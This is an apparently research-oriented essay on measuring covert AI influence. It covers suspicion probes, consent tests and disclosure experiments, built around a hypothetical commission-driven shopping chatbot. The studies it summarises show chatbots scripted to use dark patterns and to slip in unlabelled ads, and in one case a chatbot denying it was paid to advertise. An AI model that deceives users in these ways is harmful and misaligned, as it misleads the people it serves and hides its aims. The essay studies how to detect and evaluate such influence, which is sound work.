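Later work has done little to establish what suspicion probes measure. Barrett, Neuberg and Luce (2023), in *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, conclude that suspicion is a likely problem in psychological research and call for new, properly tested tools. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, they reviewed 1,130 studies in a leading social psychology journal and found that three-quarters used deception, but only 12% reported a suspicion probe. The article also quotes the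 psychologist David Chester, who would stop using the probes to exclude participants until somebody has validated the probes. He points out that groups scientists have exploited have good reason to be suspicious, so excluding suspicious people may disproportionately exclude members of those groups.

There is some evidence against the opposite worry, that probes themselves make people suspicious. Several studies had found that participants who reported suspicion behaved just as if the deception had worked, which might mean that they became suspicious only when they read the probe. The preprint *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* describes two experiments on this. When experimenters told participants about the deception just before the probe, those participants reported no more suspicion than the others, and the suspicions they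 reported did not match what they had been told. However, both groups read a probe. If the probe alone makes people suspicious, telling them about the deception may have added little. Giving the same probe to a group that was not exposed to the influence would show how much suspicion people report when there is nothing to notice.

### Choosing a measure, and what not to do with it

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed claims that people often choose for reasons they are unaware of, and argued that poor measures of awareness lay behind many of them. They set out four criteria for a good measure:

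- Reliable: things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the answers either.
- Relevant: the question should concern the information that actually drove the behaviour.
- Immediate: the question should come during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards.
- Sensitive: people should get the best possible chance to show what they know, for instance by seeing the same cues again.

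It is easy to ask users a question that isn't relevant to what influenced them. Suppose a shopper rejected the cheaper grinder because the chatbot said some buyers found it noisy. She may know this and still answer "no" when asked whether the chatbot was biased, because she doesn't know that it left out the cheaper grinder's merits. An evaluator needs to ask about both the noise comment and the omission.

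Making a test more sensitive can conflict with finding out what a user noticed at the time. Rereading the transcript would jog her memory, but it would also give her a second chance to spot the slant. One solution is to question her both before and after she rereads it. Her first answers are the better guide to what she noticed during the chat. Any improvement after rereading suggests what she could have discovered with a little effort, which matters under Susser and colleagues' definition of hidden influence.

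Researchers often try to isolate covert influence by analysing only the people whose answers suggest they were unaware of it, but this can produce a false effect. Suppose the slanted chatbot has no effect on sales, so 20% of shoppers buy the promoted grinder with either chatbot. Half of the shoppers are wary and buy it 10% of the time, and half are trusting and buy it 30% of the time. If all the wary shoppers notice the slant and the evaluator drops them, 30% of the remaining shoppers in the slanted group will have bought the grinder, compared with 20% in the neutral group. The evaluator would then report a 10-point covert effect that does not exist.

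Errors in the probe can also make influence that users noticed look unconscious. Suppose 50 of 100 shoppers notice that the chatbot is promoting a grinder, but half of them don't report it. The "unaware" group then has 75 people, 25 of whom noticed. If the promotion works only on people who notice it, perhaps because they take it as a sign of popularity, and raises their purchase rate by 30 percentage points, the "unaware" group will still show an average effect of 10 points, all of it from people who noticed. A second, independent probe would reveal some of these errors, because some of the "unaware" shoppers would report noticing. This is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to average when tested again. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and compare randomly assigned groups.

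### Flagging a manipulative message and following it

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) measured whether users noticed a chatbot's influence and whether they followed it in the same conversations. They asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris and to research a work presentation with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. At ten set points, the chatbot used a "dark pattern", a tactic that exploits people's mental habits to steer them. It flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human memories, slipped in a topic that nobody had raised, or encouraged something unwise. After each one, the user made a choice that showed whether they followed the chatbot. Once, for example, the chatbot praised one Paris hotel warmly and described a rival in one flat sentence, although the rival was cheaper and had better Google ratings.

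Four of the five groups, each of 30 people, got help from AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat. Two of these groups got a briefing on the five tactics beforehand. In the other two, the dog barked and named the suspected tactic whenever a separate AI model detected one during the chat. Everyone could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
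|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged no manipulative messages, and flagging did not differ significantly between groups. At the end, participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how present dark patterns had been. The group averages were all between 3.1 and 3.6, with no significant differences. Only the group with dismissible warnings followed the chatbot significantly less often than the unaided group. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the unaided participants.

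Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising a manipulative message and resisting it may be distinct outcomes, since resistance increased without an increase in recognition. The fall in compliance is good evidence that warnings can change choices. The evidence that people didn't notice more manipulation is weaker, because they seem to have often noticed it without flagging it. In the group that had to reply to warnings, the dog caught almost nine in ten of the scripted tactics, named the one it suspected, and blocked the chat until the user had typed something. These participants can hardly have missed the warnings, yet they flagged fewer than 1% of the manipulative messages. They may have seen no point in flagging messages the dog had already warned them about.

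Someone looking for the manipulation could usually find it. Two of the researchers read a sample of 150 messages without knowing which ones the script had marked as manipulative. Each recognised 45 of the 51 manipulative messages and wrongly picked out 2 of the 99 neutral ones, which gives a d-prime of about 3.2. Unlike the participants, they had studied the definitions and were not trying to plan a trip. A comparable d-prime cannot be calculated from the participants' flags, because the flagging rate covers only the manipulative messages and therefore gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

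The compliance rate is similarly incomplete because it covers only the choices that the chatbot steered. It doesn't measure whether the barking also put people off harmless suggestions. It may have, since the dog barked at about four supposedly neutral messages per person in the group with dismissible warnings. The chatbot also tried to manipulate every group, so it is unknown how many of the 71.7% of choices would have gone the same way after a plain suggestion.

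Participants flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed to have human memories, the highest rate for any tactic, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with these claims. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take this as a sign that recognizing a tactic did not reliably help people resist it. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 86% of these messages were not flagged, so compliance could have reached 73% even if everyone who flagged a message had refused its suggestion. Comparing choices after flagged and unflagged messages that used the same tactic would be more informative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also acknowledge that with 30 people per group, their null results on noticing rule out only large effects.

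### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), studied something closer to the grinder case. The researchers told 179 Americans that the study tested a chatbot's personality. Some participants used an ordinary chatbot. Others used one with instructions to mention a product "subtly and smoothly" in a positive light. The product was chosen to fit the topic and what the system had inferred about the user. A third group used the advertising chatbot with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an advertisement. Participants used the chatbot for four short tasks, such as drafting a cover letter, and then for anything they liked, for an intended total of about 11 minutes. The advertising chatbots mentioned products almost eight times per conversation on average.

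The questions afterwards moved roughly from general to specific. Participants first rated the chatbot's answers, then described its personality and said whether they trusted it. Next, Tang and colleagues asked whether it had mentioned any products or brands and whether participants had noticed any "sponsored" buttons. Finally, participants rated how much they felt the chatbot was advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. The question about buttons probably gave away the study's purpose before those last ratings.

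Between 67% and 88% of participants in the different advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored". Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the chatbot seem more credible. These users noticed the brands or links without realising that they were there to advertise, so asking only about brands would have greatly overstated what users knew. Even the brand figures need a comparison with the ordinary chatbot, which will also name brands when someone asks for a weekend itinerary.

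Tang and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought they could tell if a chatbot had instructions to advertise. About 35% thought they could, 35% thought they couldn't, and 30% said it would depend. These answers measure confidence and include those of people who had seen no advertisements, so they are not detection rates.

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) summarises this research for general readers. The version published by Fast Company Middle East reports that half of the participants with labelled advertisements did not notice advertising language in the answers. However, the matching figure in the 2024 paper seems to come from the question about "sponsored" buttons. Someone can miss a small button and still recognise a sales pitch, or see the button and not know which sentence it refers to. The study supports the claim that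 many people see a product in a chatbot's answer without thinking of it as an advertisement, but it doesn't establish how many.

The chat logs contained evidence the questionnaire could have missed. Roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. A user like this may notice the influence, believe the chatbot's denial, and then report nothing on the questionnaire.

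User satisfaction would not have revealed the advertising. With the more capable of the two AI models in the study, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the ordinary one. Tang and colleagues observe that most of the negative opinions appeared only after participants reached the questions about advertising. Some of the rating scales were also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.42 for the three statements about neutrality, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

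### Testing what users understand about the system

People may be wrong about a system's behaviour, or too ready to agree that it influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest measuring covertness indirectly, by how poorly people understand how the system works. Researchers already test this understanding by asking people to predict what an AI system will do, or by checking whether they trust it more when it deserves more trust.

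For the grinder chatbot, the evaluator could describe a new customer and ask the shopper which grinder the chatbot would recommend. A correct answer shows that she knows which grinder it favours, but she may think it favours that one because it is the best. It would be better to ask what the chatbot would recommend if the manufacturer stopped paying, because she can work out the answer only if she understands the chatbot's aim. Such questions have right and wrong answers, so a tendency to agree or be polite should affect the responses less. The evaluator can also ask them of people who have never used the chatbot.

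However, a general understanding of AI is a poor predictor of whether someone will notice a particular influence. An engineer who knows how language models work may know nothing about the commission, and a shopper can recognise a sales pitch without knowing anything about AI. Even after just reading definitions of all five tactics, the briefed participants in the AI Watchdog study flagged only about one manipulative message in ten.

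Familiarity with chatbots may help users more. Almost all of Tang and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT before, and one found the advertising fairly obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". But this depends on users knowing how chatbots normally behave, so it will stop helping if advertising in chatbots' answers becomes normal.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people will struggle to understand complex systems, and that even designers don't fully understand some of the systems they build. Taken literally, the proxy would therefore make almost every AI system look covert, including a spam filter that nobody objects to. A more useful test is whether people understand the particular influence being studied.

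## Asking for consent before the influence happens

An evaluator can measure whether people notice an influence only after they have used the chatbot. Consent can be measured beforehand, by accurately describing the influence to shoppers who have not undergone it and recording who agrees to it. This distinguishes influences that look alike in a study of noticing, such as the filter that hides grinders that can't be delivered and the slant toward grinders that earn a commission.

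Informed consent is agreement by someone who knows what she is agreeing to. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which Lumen Learning reproduces in a textbook, requires psychologists to tell participants a study's purpose, expected duration and procedures, and that they may decline to take part. But a full description can spoil a study, because people behave differently once they know what it is about. To get around this, psychologists can ask comparable people who will not take part whether they would consent, ask the participants to accept being misled, or ask them to accept a whole class of studies in advance.

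### Writing the description

A description for a consent test should give the aim, the method, who benefits and the likely effect. For the grinder chatbot, it might read:

"Our assistant lists one manufacturer's grinder first and describes it more warmly than the others. It mentions a fault of a cheaper rival and leaves out that rival's good points. We do this to sell more of the first grinder, because its manufacturer pays us a commission. In our tests, this raised the share of shoppers who bought that grinder from 20% to 50%."

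The last sentence needs an estimate of the untold effect, so the evaluator has to run at least a pilot experiment first.

The retailer might prefer something shorter, such as "Our assistant highlights products from selected partners to help you find a grinder you'll love." Suppose 75% of shoppers agree to the short version and 30% to the full one. The retailer could not claim that three-quarters of its customers accept the slant, because the short version didn't tell them about it.

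To find out which facts matter, the evaluator can add them to the description one at a time and show each version to a different random group. If agreement falls from 75% to 65% when the description mentions the commission, and to 35% when it adds that the chatbot leaves out a rival's merits, the omission seems to bother shoppers more than the commission does. New York's Board of Regents used a similar idea in a 1960s case about doctors who had injected hospital patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. According to *Potential Subjects View Psychology Experiments* (Mannucci, 1977), the Regents held that valid consent requires disclosure of every material fact, meaning "any fact which might influence the giving or withholding of consent".

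The outcome described also affects people's answers. In *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients*, patients rated how deceptive it is to secretly give someone a placebo. The median rating was 5 out of 10 if the person's condition improved, 9 if it stayed the same and 10 if it got worse, although the concealment was identical. Ratings for a placebo given openly also rose, from 3 to 6. People may therefore judge deceptiveness partly by how things turned out. A consent test that mentions a shopper who loves her new grinder will get more agreement than one that mentions a shopper who regrets buying it. The description should therefore say how often each outcome happens, or the evaluator should vary the outcome at random.

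More detail doesn't always help. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz, in a paper for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Appendix to Belmont Report*, cites an experiment in which longer consent forms for a drug study were more likely to confuse or intimidate people. Mannucci describes another in which researchers explained every detail of a study to potential participants, but had trouble recruiting, and some people suspected that the explanation was itself an elaborate trick. A few plain sentences and a question to check that the shopper understood them are probably better than a page of disclosures.

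### Asking people who will not take part

In surrogate consent, researchers take a sample of people from the population they plan to study, tell them everything about the experiment, and ask whether they would take part. Ellen Berscheid and colleagues proposed this in *Anticipating Informed Consent* (1973) and tried it on students. Each student read about six typical social-psychology experiments, four of them stressful. Some students read only the cover story that real participants would hear. Others also learned the procedure, or how participants tended to behave, or received a full explanation like the one experimenters give at the end. The students then rated their willingness to take part on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", and said how they thought they would have felt afterwards.

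The answers depended on how much the students knew. When the true purpose and the deceptions of the stressful experiments were explained, students expected to feel happier and more satisfied with themselves, to about the same level as in the harmless experiments. Berscheid and colleagues concluded that their method was less prone to error than the judgement of the investigator or an advisory board.

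However, they counted only "definitely not" as a refusal, so someone who would "probably not" take part counted as consenting. Mannucci found this unconvincing, since in her own study even people who ticked "not sure" often gave explanations that amounted to a no. The choice can decide the result. Suppose shoppers answer a question about the grinder chatbot like this:

| Would you agree to this? | Share of shoppers |
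|---|---|
| Definitely not | 10% |
| Probably not | 25% |
| Not sure | 15% |
| Probably | 35% |
| Definitely | 15% |

The consent rate is 90% under Berscheid and colleagues' rule, 65% if "probably not" counts as a refusal, and 50% if consent requires a yes. An evaluator should choose the rule in advance and publish the full distribution of answers.

Mannucci asked 192 students at Hunter College in New York to judge six experiments each from a set of ten. She included a Nazi experiment that exposed prisoners to freezing water to check that participants would reject something plainly monstrous, and most did. She asked whether they would take part in each experiment and whether they would vote to permit it. A majority would have permitted six of the ten experiments, but a majority would have joined only three. People often allow others to undergo what they would refuse themselves, so asking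 "Should shops be allowed to run this chatbot?" is a poor substitute for asking "Would you agree to let it advise you this way?"

Her participants seldom objected to deception itself. Two of the three experiments they liked best used false cover stories. They objected most when deception had lured people into something they would otherwise have avoided. In one such experiment, researchers staged an emergency on an aeroplane whose passengers did not know they were in a study. In another, patients with alcoholism volunteered for what they believed was a treatment and received an injection that briefly paralysed them. By analogy, shoppers might tolerate a chatbot that is labelled as a sales assistant but does not disclose its sales instructions, and be much angrier if the shop had presented it as an independent adviser. An evaluator could test this by describing the same slant to shoppers under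 both labels.

The people asked should resemble the product's users. Mannucci cites a 1973 study by Sullivan and Deiker in which 285 psychologists and 357 students judged the same four experiments, and the psychologists were stricter in 18 of 20 comparisons. A company's ethics panel could likewise be stricter than its customers, or more lenient if its members depend on the product's success.

### Agreeing to be misled without learning how

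In authorised deception, researchers ask the participants themselves to consent to being misled. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* recommends telling participants on the consent form that the investigators have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that they will receive an explanation at the end. *Mental Training for Better Achievement* used a milder version at the University of Tübingen. The researchers warned volunteers that they might not be fully informed. They then told some who received the real training that they were in the control group, and told some who received the control training that it was effective.

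Such a warning might make participants suspicious enough to spoil the results. The little evidence available is mostly reassuring. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* describes an experiment by Wiener and Erker in which 68 psychology students read transcripts of a rape trial and judged who was responsible. Half had signed a form saying that they might be "purposefully misinformed", and this made no detectable difference to their judgements. But a study this small could have missed a fairly large difference, and psychology students may expect deception anyway. In one clinical study, researchers told patients that they were withholding details of the study's purpose and found no substantial effect on how many enrolled.

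*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* adds that participants warned of deception would try to guess which part was false, with unpredictable effects, and that the warning might make some of them anxious. It also notes that people object to different things for ethical, religious or personal reasons, so a committee can't always tell which facts are safe to leave out.

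In *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, Um (2024) thinks that consent to unspecified deception is too general and suggests two ways to make it more specific. Researchers can list the possibilities without saying which applies, as when a doctor says that a pill is either a drug or a sugar pill. They can also name the subject on which they may deceive people and promise honesty about everything else. Um compares this to poker, where players accept bluffs about each other's cards but not an extra card hidden up a sleeve.

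For the grinder study, a form could say, "The chatbot may mislead you about which grinder suits you best. It will not mislead you about prices, safety or what happens to your data." The evaluator would count how many people decline, and compare the purchases of those who accept with those of a group that saw an ordinary form. The people who accept will probably be more trusting than those who decline, which could make the influence look stronger and more welcome than it would be among all shoppers.

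Authorised deception is harder to justify in a commercial product than in research. Researchers can argue that they cannot run the study without it, and they promise to explain it within the hour. A retailer that asks customers to accept unspecified misleading advice is protecting its sales and probably never intends to explain. The evaluator could still put that request to shoppers, and a high refusal rate would suggest that the business depends on not asking them.

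### Agreeing to a class of influences

General consent covers many studies at once. Stanley Milgram, in *Subject Reaction* (1977), suggested recruiting from a pool of volunteers who had already heard that some experiments mislead or upset people and had agreed to take part in such experiments. Mannucci proposed a form with separate clauses, so that a person could accept or refuse each kind of procedure, including deception.

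A chatbot could offer the same choice on a settings page. Users might decide separately whether it may favour products that pay the shop, choose arguments based on their past purchases, or urge them to keep to goals they have set. The evaluator would then need to check whether a particular influence falls within what users accepted. They could show the full description of the grinder chatbot to people who had ticked "sponsored suggestions" and ask whether they had agreed to this. If 80% of customers tick the box and half of those say they agreed to the chatbot leaving out a rival's merits, general consent covers that practice for only 40% of customers.

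Terms of service are a much weaker kind of general consent, because most people do not read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms included giving up a first-born child as payment, and 98% missed clauses like this one. Even a careful reader who accepts that a service "may personalise content" has not agreed to hear only about one grinder's merits, because she cannot tell from that phrase that this could happen.

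General consent can also outlast a person's willingness. In another paper for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, the sociologist Albert Reiss notes some evidence that signing a consent form makes it harder for people to back out. A user who ticked a consent box two years ago should therefore be able to untick it easily, and an evaluator could ask a sample of long-standing users whether they would tick it today.

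### Whether the company could defend the influence openly

A different test is whether the influencer could and would defend the influence publicly. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice should choose ones that everyone could know about and still accept. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) adapted this into a publicity principle, under which a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. They recommend the principle to companies too, and use it to reject subliminal advertising even for good causes.

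An evaluator can apply the principle by asking the retailer to write the public statement it would make if a newspaper printed the chatbot's instructions. A refusal, or a statement that leaves out the treatment of the rival grinder, is some evidence that the influence is covert. A developer can also have a model check whether it could disclose what it is doing.

The publicity principle and a consent test can give different results, because the principle depends on what a company is willing to say publicly, and companies differ in how easily they are embarrassed. A retailer might defend the commission on the grounds that shops have always promoted some products over others, even though most of its customers would refuse to take advice on those terms. It might also be too embarrassed to admit to something its customers would accept, such as a chatbot that quietly steers people away from a model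 with many returns.

A public defence also may not reach the person being influenced. The philosopher Luc Bovens, in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), distinguishes between being open about a type of influence and making each instance of it recognisable. The retailer could publish its commission policy in an annual report, and every shopper could still be unaware that the sentence she is reading is an example of that policy. Experiments are needed to find out whether an influence still works when people can recognise it.

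Surveys of nudges come closer to asking the people affected. In *Do People Like Nudges?* (2016), Sunstein found that majorities of Americans supported calorie labels, graphic warnings on cigarettes and automatic enrolment in pension plans, but only about four in ten supported subliminal advertisements in cinemas to discourage smoking and overeating. In *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), Reisch and Sunstein found that majorities in six European countries also favoured most of the nudges surveyed, though support was weaker in Hungary and Denmark.

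These surveys suggest that people do not object to all steering, and that an influence loses support when its method is hidden, even if its aim is popular. But most of the questions are about whether a government should adopt a policy for everyone. Mannucci found a gap between permitting an experiment and joining it, so approval of a policy may overstate how many people would agree to it for themselves. Approval also depends on who is doing the steering and why. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, found that people judged the same nudges more favourably when the examples served causes or politicians they supported. A question about whether chatbots may "gently encourage" users would therefore measure little unless it named the aim and the beneficiary.

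### How much a hypothetical yes is worth

Surrogate consent and surveys both give hypothetical consent, a judgement that people would agree to an influence if someone described it to them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's use of imagined agreements, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a surrogate agrees to the grinder chatbot, the shopper who later uses it still hasn't agreed to anything. The usual reply is that hypothetical consent is evidence of what people want, as when a surgeon treats an unconscious patient as most patients would wish. This reply is convincing when nobody can ask the person affected, but a shop can usually ask the shopper.

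People may also predict their own reactions badly. In Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. Forty psychiatrists predicted that fewer than 1% would obey to the end, but about 65% did. Berkowitz's paper quotes the psychologist Jonathan Freedman, who found that none of his students thought they would have given the strongest shocks. A shopper might likewise agree to the slanted chatbot because she is sure it would not work on her. Telling her that it raised purchases by 30 points among shoppers like her might help, but she could still think she was an exception.

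Predictions can also be too negative. Mannucci observes that people often fear a procedure more than they dislike it when it happens, and that Milgram's participants reported fewer bad reactions than many critics had predicted, though after a long and careful debriefing. She points out that ordinary informed consent also requires people to predict an experience they have not yet had. She proposes randomly assigning some people to read about a study and others to take part in it, then asking both groups the same questions. An evaluator could do this with the grinder chatbot. If 60% of readers agree to the influence but only 40% of informed users say they would have agreed, the description probably failed to convey something, though the users may instead be annoyed that nobody asked them.

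An average can obscure a minority's objections. Berkowitz asks whether researchers should stop an experiment if 5% of a sample would refuse, or 4%, and whether ten people with mild doubts matter more than five who object strongly. No threshold works well. The psychologist Diana Baumrind suggested abandoning a procedure if more than 5% of those consulted questioned it, but Mannucci calculated that this would have ruled out all ten of her own experiments, including a harmless game about how people behave in a panic. Majority rule would have led to different decisions depending on which of Mannucci's two questions she used.

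Um argues that a majority cannot consent on behalf of someone who objects. If someone says she would never have joined a study had she known about the deception, pointing out that most people would not have cared does not answer her objection, because the decision was hers and she did not need a good reason. On a service with a million users, a 95% approval rate leaves 50,000 people in that position.

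Mannucci treated the ratings as a guide to how careful researchers should be. She would have let the most popular experiments proceed, demanded strong justification for the disputed ones, and allowed the unpopular ones only in extraordinary circumstances, with fully informed volunteers and no deception. She also thought that researchers should heed even a few people who expected to be harmed. A similar scheme would suit AI products, and it could be improved because a chatbot can easily ask each user beforehand, whereas an experimenter often can't ask each participant without ruining the study. If 20% of people surveyed refused, that would be a reason to offer every user the choice, and an evaluator should ask any company that doesn't offer it to explain why.

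### Why nobody can consent afterwards

If a company skips all of this and tells users later, Um argues, it does not have their consent, even if they do not mind. Consent lets a person decline, which she can no longer do once the influence has happened. Taking someone's money without her permission is stealing rather than borrowing, even if she later generously lets the thief keep it. Participants who learn that a researcher deceived them can forgive it, tolerate it or withdraw their data, but they cannot go back and refuse to take part. Similarly, a shopper who learns about the commission can return the grinder, but it is too late for her to shop without the chatbot's slant.

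One objection is that some users will sincerely say they would have agreed if asked. Um replies that deceiving someone can wrong her even when the truth would not have changed what she did. For example, a person has a right not to be deceived about her bank balance, even if she had no plans for the money. Not everyone will accept such a right, and it applies less clearly to a chatbot that misleads by omission than to one that lies. But the company acted without knowing what the user would say, and would have done the same to a user who would have refused.

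Approval afterwards can still be useful evidence that a shopper wants to keep the grinder or has no complaint to pursue. If she understands the influence and can turn it off, she can also give real consent to it in future chats. Her answer may even be a better guide than a surrogate's to what the next shopper would want, because she knows what the experience is like. However, the influence itself, or the company's explanation of it, may have affected her answer. When Kenneth Ring and colleagues repeated Milgram's obedience experiment, 43% of the participants who had received no explanation regretted taking part, compared with 4% of those who had received one.

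## Telling some users and not others

To find out whether users would act differently if they knew about an AI system's influence, an evaluator can tell a random half of them about it and compare what the two halves do. Asking shoppers whether they would agree to a slanted chatbot, for example, doesn't reveal what they would buy if they knew about the slant while choosing. Psychologists have tested nudges this way for more than a decade, and several research groups did the same with AI systems in 2026. In some of these experiments disclosure made no detectable difference, and in one it removed 78% of the change in people's beliefs. The researchers differed in what they told people and when, which may explain much of the variation in results.

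### Designing the disclosure

The evaluator first has to decide which facts to disclose. A label that reads "You are chatting with an AI" doesn't disclose the manufacturer's commission. A "Sponsored" label, which *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested on books, discloses that somebody paid, but not how the chatbot is steering the shopper. A fuller notice could add the aim, the method and the likely effect, or quote the retailer's instructions. Including everything in one notice gives disclosure the best chance of having an effect, but if sales of the grinder fall, the evaluator won't know which fact put shoppers off. In a follow-up experiment, the evaluator could tell one group only about the commission and another only about the missing praise for the rival.

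The notice can also be general or specific. A shopper who reads a general notice, such as "Chatbots can be instructed to promote products," doesn't learn which grinder to doubt. The evaluator needs a specific notice to estimate the transparency counterfactual, because it concerns this particular influence. A general notice is better for testing whether a standard warning on every chatbot would protect people from influences that nobody has identified yet.

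When users see the notice also affects the result. A shopper who reads it before the chat can discount the chatbot's praise from the start, though she may have forgotten it by the tenth message. A notice during the chat can point to the sentence she is reading, but she has already read the earlier messages without it. Suppose the slanted chatbot raises sales by 30 percentage points, 10 of them in its first three replies. If a notice after the third reply blocked all later influence but didn't undo any of the earlier influence, the told effect would still be 10 points. Any interruption may also change what people do, so the untold group should see an equally long pop-up on a neutral subject, such as delivery times.

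Keeping the chatbot's messages the same in both groups is harder. A shopper who has read about the commission may ask the chatbot whether it is being paid, and the chatbot may respond by praising the rival or pushing harder. The difference between the groups would then come partly from what the shoppers knew and partly from how the chatbot reacted.

Human advisers also change their behaviour. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid some advisers more when other participants overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even higher estimates than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

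An evaluator can avoid the problem by showing everyone the same prewritten messages, but this no longer resembles a chat. The alternative is to give a live chatbot the same instructions in both groups without telling it who has read the notice, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their political chatbot. The conversations can still differ. People who had read that chatbot's instructions wrote an average of 3.4 messages, while people who had read nothing wrote 3.0. A live comparison measures the effect disclosure would have in the real product, including any change in the chatbot's behaviour. Raters who don't know which group a transcript came from can measure that change by scoring how hard the chatbot tried to persuade the user.

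### Whether a warning also makes people reject good advice

The four-group design can also test whether a warning makes people reject good advice, because one group of shoppers reads the notice and then uses the neutral chatbot. This works only if the neutral chatbot recommends something. The invented figures below are the share of shoppers who follow the chatbot's recommendation.

| | Slanted recommendation | Honest recommendation |
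|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 60% |
| Warning A | 40% | 57% |
| Warning B | 40% | 40% |

In an experiment that used only the slanted chatbot, the two warnings would appear equally effective. But warning A helps shoppers tell bad advice from good, whereas warning B just makes them trust chatbots less. If most of the chatbots they use are honest, warning B could easily leave them worse off.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that warnings can make accurate advice less persuasive. The 2,144 American participants each held a common misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.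 ChatGPT then tried to talk participants out of their misconception, under instructions to argue for the consensus among academic economists and to stay truthful.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning, a 23% smaller effect, and by 0.86 points after the stronger one, a 28% smaller effect. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

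This is not a pure test of good advice, because ChatGPT was trying to persuade people without telling them. A better test would give the same warning to users of a truthful chatbot and users of a misleading one. Few AI experiments have included a warned group with no hidden influence. The others can show that a warning made people harder to influence, but not that it made them better at judging advice.

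### Defaults that people know about

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change. Bovens suspected that nudges work best when people don't know about them. If so, telling people about a default should weaken its effect.

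Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the care someone wants if they become too ill to tell doctors. The form had a default that favoured either prolonging life or relieving discomfort. Some participants learned about the default before they chose. Others learned about it afterwards and could then revise their answers, so their first answers show how people chose without being told. The default still influenced the choices of those told in advance.

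*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which 480 people could give part of a €10 payment to climate protection. Most groups saw a default contribution. One of these groups read that the default might influence them, another read what it was for, and a third read both. The default raised contributions, and none of the three notices significantly changed its effect.

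Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, also found that disclosure did little to weaken the effect of defaults on consumer choices. Prompting people to think about their own preferences worked better than telling them what the default was for, which led the researchers to conclude that people did not know how to correct for the influence.

These results are good evidence that defaults don't depend on secrecy, but much weaker evidence that people endorse the defaults. Steffel and colleagues' participants apparently kept the default partly because knowing about it did not help them resist its influence. People may also keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they take it as a recommendation, and a notice removes neither reason. The studies could also have missed a moderate drop in the default's effect. Bruns and colleagues had about 96 people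 in each of their five groups, and a comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

The same may not hold for chatbots. Someone who learns about a default can see the alternative and choose it with a click, but a shopper who learns that the chatbot left out the rival grinder's merits still doesn't know what those merits are.

### Labels that identify the adviser as an AI

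The simplest disclosure is that the user is talking to a machine, which EU law has required chatbot providers to make clear since August 2026. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added a prominent label and a permanent banner saying so, the chatbot shifted attitudes by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 without the label. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but so did 29.5% of those who saw no label. In every group, including the unlabelled one, 98% to 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI, so the label told them what they already knew.

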